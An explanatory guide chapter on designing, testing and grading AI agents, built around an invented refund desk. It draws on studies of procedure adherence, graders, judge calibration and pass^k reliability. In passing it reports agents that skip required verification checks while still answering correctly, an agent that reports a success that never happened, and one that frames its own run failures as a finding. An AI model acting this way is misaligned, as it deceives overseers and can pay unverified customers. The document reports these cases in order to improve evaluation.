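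Rule-based control suits work whose stages are stable and known. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), a paper on assigning customs codes to goods, summarises its advantages: results vary less, faults are easier to find, and costs are easier to control. Pan and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 teams they interviewed use fixed workflows. However, a fixed workflow stops when something happens that its designers did not foresee. At the refund desk this may be an advantage, provided that the stopped request goes to a clerk.

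### The same procedure, whole or one step at a time

In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) tested what happens when software, rather than the model, controls the order of the steps. Their tasks came from *SOP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of more than 2,000 tasks in business fields such as healthcare, logistics and finance. A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a company's written instructions for a job. Human experts wrote the benchmark's procedures, and its tools are simulations that return prepared answers.

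The experiment consisted of 15,475 trials in 13 of the benchmark's domains, using four models that anyone can download: the small Ministral 3 8B and the larger DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5. Each model worked from the same procedure in two ways. In one, the prompt contained the whole procedure and the model managed its own progress. In the other, a server released one step at a time, waiting for the model to report on each step before releasing the next.

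The researchers counted a trial as following the procedure if the model called at least half of the tools they expected for that task. A model's adherence is the share of its trials that met this test. Grounded accuracy is the share of all trials in which the model met the test and gave the correct answer, while raw accuracy counts every correct answer. These results cover 12 domains because the procedure in the thirteenth branched too widely for the test to work.

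| Model | Adherence, whole procedure → one step at a time | Grounded accuracy, whole procedure → one step at a time | Change in raw accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 (could be chance) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 |

Adherence rose for every model, from 76–95% to 95–99%. The smallest model gained 6.5 points of grounded accuracy, but about two-thirds of that gain came from correct answers it had previously reached by a shortcut and now reached through the procedure. The larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of raw accuracy. Their grounded accuracy changed little, except for GLM 5, which lost 2.9 points.

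The most worrying result comes from a domain in which the agent checks a business before accepting it as a customer. With the whole procedure in the prompt, 31–49% of each model's correct answers came from trials that failed the adherence test. A trial failed if the agent ran fewer than half of the required checks, although Schabert and Peters write in their introduction that the agent ran none in these trials. Kimi K2.5 answered 71 of the 90 tasks correctly but failed the adherence test in 34 of those 71. When it received one step at a time, it answered only 54 correctly, but passed the test in all 54.

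A company that graded only the answers would have preferred the first version, and would have accepted customers without the checks that are supposed to catch the unusual, dishonest ones. A model may be able to predict the usual answer from the application form, but the checks matter most when the usual answer is wrong.

The adherence test is loose, as Schabert and Peters acknowledge. It doesn't check the order of the calls, what information the model sent to each tool, or whether the model used the reply. If the test required every expected tool, the advantage would reverse for two of the larger models, with GLM 5 falling from 87% to 84% and Kimi K2.5 from 89% to 83%. The researchers argue that this stricter test is also unreliable, because the benchmark does not list which tools each task really needs. The improvement is solid for the small model, but for the larger ones it depends on how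 adherence is defined.

The experiment also favoured the step-by-step method in other ways. The researchers used that method's records to fix faults in the procedures, working on the same tasks for which they later reported results, and did not do the same with the other method's records. The step-by-step version also gave the model extra advice, so the order of delivery may not explain the whole difference. The step-by-step method cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much per trial as the other, though storing and reusing the repeated text would reduce that.

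The results also varied by domain. Averaged over the four models, grounded accuracy rose by 39.8 points in a domain about detecting fake web traffic, where models had mostly ignored the written procedure. It fell by 21.6 points in video classification, where the right next step depends on earlier results and a model that cannot look ahead may take the wrong branch. The refund procedure also branches, for example when a parcel is missing, so a server that released its steps in a fixed order could do harm. Code that chooses the next step based on the last result would suit this procedure better.

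A system that enforces a procedure will be consistently wrong if the procedure or a tool it uses is wrong. In one domain that Schabert and Peters excluded, a faulty barcode tool contradicted the benchmark's answers in 41% of cases. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 57% when given the whole procedure, because it ignored the tool and read the answer from the input. It scored 45% when it followed each step.

Step-by-step records made it possible to find such faults. In one customer service procedure, the records showed that models decided to escalate a case before considering whether it was already resolved. Reversing the order of those two options cut the step-by-step method's disadvantage in that domain from 14 points to 4.

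How a procedure is written may matter more than how it is delivered. In a separate comparison, Schabert and Peters rewrote informal procedures with words such as MUST and MAY, exact tool names and clear thresholds. DeepSeek V3.2's raw accuracy rose from 61% to 83%, although some of the gain came from shortcuts. A team that has just mapped its work already has most of the material for such a rewrite.

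For a single essential check, code can give the invented shop a firmer guarantee than either method. The code can verify the customer itself and block the payment unless verification succeeds, so no model can skip the check.

### Do stronger models make this unnecessary?

Some researchers think that dividing up the work mainly compensates for weak models and is becoming unnecessary. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on travel booking, technical support and insurance claims. One gave the model the entire procedure, while the other used LangGraph, a popular program that gives the model the instructions for one step at a time and makes extra model calls to choose between branches. A second model played the customer in 200 conversations for each combination of method and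 procedure.

Given the whole procedure, the model failed in 11.5% of travel, 0.5% of support and 5% of insurance conversations. When LangGraph divided the procedure, the model failed in 24%, 9% and 17%. GPT-4.1, a judge model from another company, also scored the whole-procedure version higher on completing the task, using the customer's information accurately and staying consistent. The divided version lost track of what customers had said and sometimes took a wrong branch, after which every later question was wrong.

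*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) provides similar evidence from machine-learning engineering. It compared one long session with a few simple tools against four elaborate harnesses, using the same models and time limit. The simple session matched or beat all four with every leading model tested. One elaborate harness was ahead on average with a smaller model, though the difference could be chance. The largest improvement came from letting the model run code and see the results itself, and encouraging it to delegate to other agents brought no improvement.

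The advantage of a good harness also seems to shrink as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results on software engineering tasks. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. With Claude Opus 4.5, a harness of about 100 lines of code reached 76.8%, and a far larger one reached 77.6%.

These experiments give only limited evidence on whether to use ordinary code. Dennis and colleagues studied conversations that involved no databases or payments, and in their divided version a model chose each branch. Code that compared a purchase date with a deadline would not have made those routing errors. Brilliantov and colleagues scored the final result, which is nearly all that matters in a machine-learning contest. When an agent handles refunds, the steps it takes also matter, because a correct payment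 to a customer nobody verified is still a failure.

There is also evidence that structure can help strong models. In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) converted a bank's rules into program-like text and tested it on SOPBench (a different benchmark from SOP-Bench). DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 70.4% of the tasks with the original wording and 86.4% with the converted text. When software also limited the model's view to the part it was working on, it passed 92.8%. The older and weaker GPT-4o-mini rose from 60.8% to 75.2% with the converted text, but fell to 48.8% when it saw only one part.

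Schabert and Peters found the opposite, since their small model gained the most from seeing one step at a time. The results probably differ because Yu and colleagues required the model to keep track of its own place by telling the software when it entered or left each part, while Schabert and Peters' server supplied the next step. Showing a weak model one step at a time can therefore make its job easier if the software keeps track of the current step, but harder if the model has to.

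Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent also depends on how hard the task is. In *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026), a team answered 40.5% of questions about long documents correctly, compared with 48% for a single agent using the same small model. On a deliberately harder version of the test, the team scored 51.6% and the single agent 12.3%. If a company's requests are mostly routine, its results should be closer to those on the ordinary version.

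*LLM-as-Code* argues more generally that no improvement in models will remove the problem, because a model selects its words by sampling from probabilities, which cannot guarantee that it executes a sequence of steps exactly. That is true, but ordinary code has faults too, so the lack of a guarantee is a weaker objection than it seems. If a model verified customers correctly 99.99% of the time, the invented desk would make about one verification mistake every ten weeks, and its clerks may well make more.

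That figure holds only if customers make ordinary requests. Someone who wants another person's refund can keep rewording a message until the model accepts it, so the error rate on honest requests is a poor guide to the rate on dishonest ones. Code that compares the account holder with the payment's recipient gives the same result however the message is worded, although a thief might still get around it with a stolen password.

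Newer models are not always better at following procedures. With one type of agent in SOP-Bench, Claude 4 Opus completed 72.4% of tasks, while the later Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 63.3%. Opus belonged to a larger and more expensive line of models, so this is not a clean comparison of old and new. Both models are now well behind the best ones, and none of the other experiments described here used today's strongest models either.

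The invented desk could follow one position for some of its seven steps and the other for the rest. A strong model may well read the request, judge eligibility and write the reply better in one conversation than in three separate calls, because it has the whole case in its context. The shop could combine those steps and leave the other four in code, where they are cheap to run and easy to inspect. Each time it considers a new model, it could run the same past requests through both arrangements and count wrong refunds and skipped checks separately.

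## Writing test cases and choosing graders

Before the invented shop can test different arrangements on past requests and count the mistakes, someone has to decide the right result for each request and how a grader will recognise it. Anthropic's guide for builders recommends collecting real cases, wording each one so that experts agree on the verdict, and proving that it can be solved. It also recommends including cases where the agent should not act and starting every trial from the same state. The team can get a baseline by checking how staff do on the same cases.

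### Collecting the first cases

Anthropic considers 20 to 50 test cases enough at first, though teams often put off testing because they think they need hundreds. A small set is enough early on because changes to the agent tend to have large effects. A mature agent needs more and harder cases because each further change has a smaller effect.

Test cases should come from real failures. If the agent already has users, their complaints and bug reports will supply some, and Anthropic suggests starting with the problems that affect users most. Before release, developers can write down what they already check by hand. The hypothetical desk has no agent yet, but it can draw cases from the 200 past requests that two clerks reviewed, including 44 that the written policy did not settle.

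When real cases are scarce, a model can write test cases. *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) warns that a model asked just for test questions produces generic, repetitive ones. Husain and Shankar advise choosing a few dimensions along which requests vary and writing about 20 combinations by hand. A model can then add more combinations and, in a separate step, turn each one into a message. At the desk, one combination might be a lost parcel, an angry customer and a second complaint. Such cases test how well the agent handles varied wording, but they can't reflect facts the model doesn't have, such as which courier is unreliable.

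### What goes into a test case

Two experts working separately would give the same verdict on a good test case. "The agent should handle the complaint appropriately" is too vague, because one expert might expect a refund and another an apology. Anthropic also asks whether the experts could pass the case themselves. If they couldn't, the case needs rewriting.

Husain and Shankar, who have taught evaluation to more than 700 engineers and product managers, prefer to give one expert the final say on quality. They argue that having several reviewers tends to cause conflict and delay. A team can follow both pieces of advice by having two clerks judge each draft case separately, to reveal unclear wording, and letting the manager settle disagreements.

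One of the desk's cases might look like this:

| Part of the case | Lost parcel, unreliable courier |
|---|---|
| Starting state | One order for a kettle at 40, paid by card; the courier's record shows a delivery; no earlier refund |
| Customer's message | "My kettle never came." |
| Required outcome | Exactly one payment of 40 to the original card; request closed with the reason code for a missing parcel |
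| Forbidden outcome | Any change to another order |
| Required on the way | The customer's identity verified before the payment |
| Reference solution | A clerk's own handling of the request in the test system |

The agent must be able to find out every requirement that the grader checks. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of technical tasks. If a task requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, and the grader checks only one folder, an agent can fail even if its script is correct. The desk's agent would have the same problem if the grader required a reason code that wasn't in its instructions.

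A reference solution is a known result that passes every grader. It proves that the case can be solved and that the graders accept the solution. If the clerk's correct handling of the kettle request fails, the team can find the mistake in the test before blaming an agent for it. When a leading model fails a task in all of many trials, Anthropic finds that the task is more often broken than too hard.

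Each trial also needs a fresh copy of the starting state. Suppose the first trial refunds the kettle and nobody resets the test system. In the second trial, the agent finds an order that already has a refund, correctly declines to pay again, and fails the test. Leftover data can cause a series of failures like this, which look like evidence against the agent. Apart from the disposable data, the agent under test should work in roughly the same way as the one customers will use.

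### Sixty cases for the refund desk

The invented desk settles on 60 cases:

| Group | Cases | What they contain | The agent passes if it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 30 | 18 requests that the policy says to pay, 12 that it says to refuse | pays or refuses correctly, with the right reason code |
| Recurring exceptions | 20 | The unreliable courier, gift sets, returns that were late because the shop sent the wrong label | applies the rule that the manager approved |
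| For a person | 10 | Requests that no rule settles, and a customer who has died | hands the request over, pays nothing and promises nothing |

The test includes the 12 refusals and the ten handovers because an agent could score well on a one-sided test by always doing the same thing. If all 60 customers deserved a refund, an agent that paid everybody would score 100%. Anthropic met this problem when it tested web search in its chatbot. A model tested only on questions that need a search may learn to search for almost everything, so the team added questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. The team still needed many rounds of changes to get the balance right. At the desk, an agent that handed every difficult request to a clerk would pass the last group but fail the exceptions.

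Most of the cases come from the 200 sampled requests. The clerks supply the bereavement case from memory, because a sample of that size probably wouldn't include one. If a developer later copies a case into the agent's instructions as an example, the team should replace it in the test set, because the instructions now contain the answer.

The desk can get a baseline for these past requests with little extra work, because the files contain the clerks' original decisions. Suppose those decisions match the agreed answers in 29 of the 30 routine cases and 16 of the 20 exceptions, and the clerks consulted a supervisor, as they should have, in seven of the remaining ten cases. The clerks then score 52 out of 60, or 87%.

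That score understates how well the clerks do in an ordinary week, because the test set deliberately contains a larger share of hard cases. The desk receives about 780 routine requests a week, 170 exceptions and 50 that need a person's decision. At their error rates, the clerks get about 26, 34 and 15 of these wrong, or 75 out of 1,000, which makes them about 92.5% accurate. The team must weight the agent's results the same way before using them to predict an ordinary week. Both estimates are uncertain, because one more mistake on a routine test case would add 26 wrong requests to the weekly total.

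It may also be unfair to count some of the mismatches against the clerks. If the manager rejected one of their habits while the team was mapping the work, past decisions that followed it count as wrong, even though every clerk would have made them. The team should mark those cases, or it will credit the agent with an improvement that came from the new rule.

### Reading transcripts before choosing measures

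A team that picks its measures before studying failures tends to pick general ones, such as helpfulness or coherence, which many software packages offer ready-made. Husain and Shankar advise against relying on these because a good score does not mean that the product works. They recommend starting with error analysis, in which an expert reads transcripts and sorts the failures. The team then decides what to measure.

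The expert reads each transcript and writes a free-form note on the first thing that went wrong, because the first failure often causes the later ones. The expert then groups similar notes, names each group and counts the failures in it. The expert keeps reading until new transcripts contain no new kinds of failure, which Husain and Shankar expect to take at least 100 transcripts.

Suppose an early prototype at the example desk handles 100 other past requests in the test system, and the reviewing clerk finds failures in 24. In 11 of these, the customer mentioned two orders and the agent dealt with only one. In seven, the agent promised a payment date that the shop cannot guarantee. In four, it misread a date, and the remaining two fit no group.

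The developers would probably not have thought to measure promised payment dates beforehand. They don't need to measure the misread dates, because they can prevent them by taking the date from the order record. Husain and Shankar advise building automated graders only for failures that remain after simple fixes like this one.

A model can speed up the sorting, but it is a poor substitute for a person's first reading. It may file repeated complaints about lag under a broad heading such as performance, and the team may never notice that slow replies are the main problem. Husain and Shankar suggest that a person annotate 30 to 50 transcripts before asking a model to propose groups, and then check the results.

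Husain and Shankar spent 60% to 80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in the projects they have worked on. They sell a course on the subject, and a small internal tool may not justify that much effort. But they spent most of that time understanding failures. A team without tests would still have to do that work later, while customers wait.

Anthropic recommends writing tests for a planned ability before the agent has it. Husain and Shankar generally advise against this, because a language model can fail in so many ways that a team will waste effort testing for errors that never happen. They make an exception for constraints that are clear from the start, such as never mentioning a competitor.

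How many tests a team can write in advance depends on how well it knows the work. The invented desk knows that it must verify the customer and then pay a valid refund once, so it can write those tests before it builds anything. It can't yet know how the agent's replies will confuse people. Husain and Shankar also cite research showing that reviewers' standards shift as they read a model's output. A clerk who has seen seven promised dates may judge the first more harshly than before, so the clerk should recheck the early notes at the end.

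### Programs, model judges and experts

Anthropic recommends grading with a program wherever one will do, with a model judge where the answer needs interpretation, and with experts mainly to check the other two graders.

| Grader | Strengths | Weaknesses | Use at the invented desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Fast, cheap, gives the same verdict every time | Rejects correct answers in a form nobody expected | Was there exactly one payment, of the right sum? |
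| Model judge | Interprets free text, handles large volumes | Can vary between runs; needs checking against experts | Does the refusal give the customer the right reason? |
| Expert | Understands unusual cases and sets the standard | Slow and expensive; experts can disagree | Was it reasonable to hand this request over? |

Programs can do most of the grading at the desk, because the test system records payments, reason codes and handovers. Only the wording of the replies needs a reader. A clerk could read all 60 replies in two hours, at two minutes each, so the desk doesn't need a model judge for a single round. If it ran each case ten times, the reading would take 20 hours after every change, and a model judge would become worthwhile.

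A judge also takes work to build and maintain. Husain and Shankar estimate that it needs at least 100 examples labelled by people, weekly maintenance, and coordination between developers and experts. They would therefore reserve judges for problems a team will return to repeatedly.

The instructions to a judge need as much care as the test cases. Anthropic advises giving it a clear rubric and using a separate judge for each quality, since one that grades accuracy, tone and completeness together is harder to check. The judge should also be able to answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, because otherwise it may invent a reason for its verdict. According to Husain and Shankar, the judge can usually be the same model as the agent if its question is narrow, but they would not use the same model for open-ended opinions about quality.

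Husain and Shankar also prefer pass-or-fail grades to a scale from 1 to 5, because reviewers disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and tend to choose the middle when unsure. Anthropic recommends giving partial credit, because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to pay is better than one that fails immediately. Separate pass-or-fail checks can satisfy both recommendations. The desk could record whether the agent found the order, verified the customer, paid the right sum and gave the right reason, and count the case as passed only if all four checks passed.

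### The agent's report, the outcome and the path

A grader should check what the agent actually changed, because an agent can report a success that never happened, as SaaStr's agent did. Anthropic describes tests of web-browsing agents in which the grader checks the shop's database for an order instead of accepting a confirmation page. Husain and Shankar would have an expert check whether the appointment exists rather than whether the call to the booking tool succeeded, because a successful call may still have booked the wrong day.

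Anthropic found that tests requiring an exact sequence of tool calls were too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test designers did not expect. An agent at the desk might look up the delivery record before the purchase date and still give the customer the same refund.

But the final state doesn't always show whether the agent did the work properly. Schabert and Peters found agents that gave correct answers about business customers without making most of the required checks. At the desk, a payment to an honest customer looks the same in the database whether or not the agent verified the customer. The final state also may not show that the agent read other people's orders, or deleted a record and restored it.

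The desk can handle this by testing a few conditions on the agent's steps and leaving the rest free. The identity check must come before the payment, and the agent must not open another customer's orders or try to exceed its limit. Anthropic advises grading results rather than the steps taken, but its sketch of a refund test includes a required identity check, so the advice evidently allows such conditions.

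### Good work that failed the test

Graders make mistakes too. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher found that the grading program rejected 96.12 in one case because it required 96.124991…. Some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness, so nobody could have reproduced their expected results exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and ran the model in a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

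Because Anthropic made both changes, the two published scores don't show how much of the 53-point difference came from the grading and how much from the harness. Neither change made the model more capable, so a company that had trusted the first score might have rejected a model that could do nearly all the work.

Some of METR's time horizon tasks had a subtler fault. The instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. As a result, models that ignored the instruction and kept going did better than models that followed it. A company that used such a test to choose an agent would favor models that disregard instructions.

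In the flight-booking case, the same model was marked as failing because it used a loophole to help a customer. This case is harder to classify because the grader worked as its designers intended. The case came from τ2-bench, a benchmark in which one model plays a customer and the agent handles the request under a company's policy.

Suppose the invented shop refuses refunds on sale items but allows exchanges. An agent exchanges a sale kettle for a full-price one of the same value, then refunds the second kettle. This satisfies the customer and breaks no written rule. If the manager approves, the team should rewrite the test case to accept this route. If not, the manager should close the loophole in the policy, and the case can still require a refusal. If neither the policy nor the case changes, the test will fail an agent that followed the written policy, and customers will still be able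 to use the loophole.

People found all three faults by examining individual trials in detail. Anthropic does not accept a score until someone has done this. Teams are more likely to investigate a low score than a high one, so a grader that is too lenient may go unnoticed much longer than one that is too strict. The desk's reviewer should therefore read some of the trials that passed.

### Calibrating a model judge

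A model judge's pass rate usually differs from the share of work that is good. To correct the rate, a team has to know how often the judge passes good work and how often it passes bad work.

Suppose the invented desk's agent drafts replies to 1,000 past requests, and a judge decides whether each reply explains the decision correctly. The judge passes 880, or 88%. From comparisons with the clerks' verdicts, the team knows that it passes 98% of good replies and 40% of bad ones. If θ is the true share of good replies, then

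0.88 = 0.98θ + 0.40(1 − θ)

and so

θ = (0.88 − 0.40)/(0.98 − 0.40) = 0.83

About 828 replies are good and 172 are bad. The judge passed 69 of the bad ones and rejected 17 of the good ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests such as medical screening.

This judge's uncorrected pass rate is too high for any agent whose true rate is below about 95% and too low for any agent above that. It also understates improvements. If the share of good replies rose from 83% to 93%, the judge's pass rate would rise only from 88% to 94%.

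The 98% and the 40% are estimates, and their precision depends on how many replies the experts have labelled. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. With labels for 50 good and 50 bad replies, the interval for the true rate at the desk runs from about 76% to 95%. With 100 of each, it narrows to between 77% and 90%. Having the judge read more replies would help little, because even an unlimited number would only cut that 13-point range to about 11 points. In a worked example with a different judge, Lee and colleagues also needed about 200 labels for an interval ten points wide.

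At two minutes each, 200 labels would take a clerk less than seven hours. Finding enough bad replies is harder, because only about 17% of the desk's replies are bad. To find 100 bad ones, a clerk labelling randomly chosen replies would have to read about 580, which takes 19 hours. Searching only the replies that the judge rejected would be quicker, but every bad reply found there is one that the judge caught, so the judge would wrongly appear to catch them all.

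Lee and colleagues suggest starting with ten good and ten bad examples and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. For the desk's judge, their formula implies that 200 labels would be best divided into about 115 good replies and 85 bad ones.

#### How the corrected estimate goes wrong

Some judges are too weak for their pass rates to be usefully corrected. Youden's J measures a judge's strength as the share of good work it passes minus the share of bad work it passes, which is 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58 for the desk's judge. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that passes good and bad work equally often has a J of 0. The correction divides by J, so any error in the other figures grows as J shrinks. With a J of 0.1, a one-point error in the observed pass rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

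Reusing the labels for a new model can be even more misleading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on MMLU-Pro, a public benchmark. On the biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from one model but 0.09 for answers from another. A correction that assumed the judge graded both models equally well put them in the wrong order, with apparently high confidence.

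The same could happen at the desk. Suppose only 80% of a new model's replies are good, but its replies are more persuasive, so the judge now passes 60% of the bad ones. The judge passes 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20 ≈ 90% of all its replies. If the team corrects this with the old figure of 40%, it estimates that 87% are good. The new model then appears to be four points better than the old one, when it is actually three points worse.

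The remedy is to label some of each new model's replies and compare the judge's J on both models. Fiedler also examined a correction called PPI++, which starts from the experts' verdicts on the model under test and uses the judge only to adjust them. It stayed reliable in simulations where the reused correction failed, but it needs new labels for each model, so it doesn't save the labeling work that reuse would.

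All these methods treat the experts' labels as correct. If the clerks are wrong about late returns, a well-calibrated judge will reproduce their mistake.

### Why public benchmarks are not enough

A model that scores well on published benchmarks may still fall short on an organization's own work, so choosing a model by its scores can't replace writing test cases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks and has also tested models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that top the index.

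In an earlier round of the study, in October, the researchers gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the design of experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Each score is the share of an employee's quality requirements that the work met. The leaders in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of that work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set too low a text limit for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about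 the models.

Epoch's study is small, and its selection of tasks makes models look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A set that drops tasks once a model can do them will contain mostly failures. This affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between models, which a company needs when choosing one.

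A model that leads a benchmark overall can still be weak at particular kinds of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but describes it as bad at software engineering. The 11 fields don't include customer service, so the ranking is little help to a refund desk.

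Some public benchmarks also have faults. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch's latest reviews verified one benchmark and found three flawed, while four others did not provide enough information for a verdict.

A company can borrow the method behind *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) even if it can't use the scores. *AlphaEval* has 94 tasks, built from the requirements of seven companies that use agents in their main business. The researchers found partner companies, identified what each one needed, turned those needs into tasks with automated grading, and revised the tasks with the companies' experts. Turning needs into tasks takes the most care, because companies describe their needs loosely and leave out what every insider knows. Most fields needed several kinds of grader. A team that has mapped its own workflow already has the material for the first two steps.

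The best combination of model and agent software, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. Results ranged from 30 in human resources to 62 in technology research, so a company that wanted an agent for recruitment could not have relied on the average. The models tested are now well behind the best ones, so their scores don't show how well a current agent would do.

Lu and colleagues also surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Seventeen had little confidence that a model update would improve their product, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task. Seven had no explicit criteria for judging their agents.

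A model's published scores may not carry over when the same model runs in another product. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 in Claude Code but only 53.45 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A company that chose a model from a ranking and then ran it in a different harness could lose more performance than it gained by choosing well, and it would find out only by running its own test cases.

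## Reading the results: consistency, severity and sample size

Suppose an agent at the invented refund desk passes 54 of the 60 test cases, or 90%, and the clerks passed 52. That small lead is weak evidence that the agent is better. The agent might fail a different six cases if it took the same test tomorrow. The score also counts a wrong reason code and a payment to a stranger as one failure each, and another 60 cases could easily have produced 51 passes or 57.

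### Two agents that both average 90%

Anthropic's guide describes two ways to score repeated trials. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% chance of success in each trial passes all three trials about 42% of the time and at least one of them 98% of the time.

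For a whole test set, a team calculates the figure for each task and then averages the results. Averaging the success rates first would hide the difference between these two imaginary agents:

| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success on each task | 90% on every task | 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth |
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 99.999% | 90% |
| pass^5 | 59% | 90% |

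These are the two extremes, so any agent that averages 90% has a pass^5 between 59% and 90%, depending on how unevenly its failures are spread across tasks. METR's results for GPT-5, which was inconsistent on only some tasks, lie between the two.

The steady agent is easier to deploy at the refund desk, although both would get about 100 of the week's 1,000 requests wrong. If the steady agent fails only on gift sets, the shop can send those 100 requests to clerks, which takes ten hours a week, and leave the other 900 to the agent. The erratic agent might fail on any request, so a clerk would have to review all 1,000, which would take about 33 hours. Developers can also reproduce a steady failure, which makes its cause easier to find.

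This advantage disappears if nobody can recognise the difficult requests beforehand. The steady agent is then worse in one respect, because a customer it wrongly refuses will be refused on every attempt.

The erratic agent is more useful where a program can check each attempt and a failed attempt does no harm, as with much coding work. It would almost always succeed within five attempts, while the steady agent would fail all five at any task it failed once. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which tested coding agents five times per task on software they had not seen before, found a milder version of this contrast between two leading models. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once but only 9 every time, while GPT-6 Astra solved 36 at least once and 15 every time. The refund desk usually can't recover a wrong payment, so it gets only one attempt and should care more about how many tasks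 an agent solves every time.

Comparing total scores across repeated runs of a test does not reveal this kind of inconsistency. In the same study, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most variable results on individual tasks but the most stable total score, because the ups and downs cancelled out.

Some consistent failures affect nearly every model. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts. The best agent did so on 11% of them. A company with similar work would gain little by repeating the task or switching models.

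### Repeated runs on business tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested more recent models on work closer to the refund desk's, running agents 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of the tasks, but its pass^20 was only 18%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 48%.

GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average success, with 58%, but second on pass^20, with 47%. If its chance of success were 58% on each task, its pass^20 would be about 0.002%. Most of its successes must therefore come from tasks it almost always completes, so it is much closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one. A company that ranked models by average success would have placed it behind less dependable models.

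Teams that compare published pass^k figures need to check how each one was calculated. *WRIT* (2026), a paper on training customer-facing agents, uses the standard method. If a task succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain no failure:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. With nine successes in ten trials, half of the possible groups of five exclude the failed trial, so the task scores 50%. A simpler method raises the observed success rate to the power k, which gives 0.9^5, or 59%, but on average this method overestimates.

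*One Success Isn't Reliability* uses the simpler method, which raises each task's success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs therefore counts as 0.95^20, or 36%, even though it failed once. This is why the older GPT-5.2 has a published pass^20 of 11.75%, although it completed only 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) in all 20 runs.

### Four kinds of reliability

Consistency is only part of what a company needs from an agent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and propose 12 measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

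**Consistency** is whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. If p is the share of runs at a task that succeed, outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half the runs succeed. Over many runs, the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 on every task, while the steady agent scores 1.0 because it also fails consistently. With only five runs per task, the erratic agent would average about 0.71, because small samples tend to make an agent look more consistent than it is.

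Other consistency measurements compare the types of action the agent takes, their order, and the resources it uses. Resource consistency is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of a quantity such as cost or time, divided by its mean. If the standard deviation of cost is half the mean, the score is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

**Robustness** is whether the agent copes with failed tools, changed data formats and reworded requests. For each of these, the score is

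accuracy under the changed condition / normal accuracy

with a maximum of 1. An agent that gets 80% of requests right as written and 72% when customers word them differently scores 0.9.

**Predictability** is whether the agent's stated confidence is a guide to its success. The main measurement, based on the Brier score, is 1 minus the average of

(c − y)²

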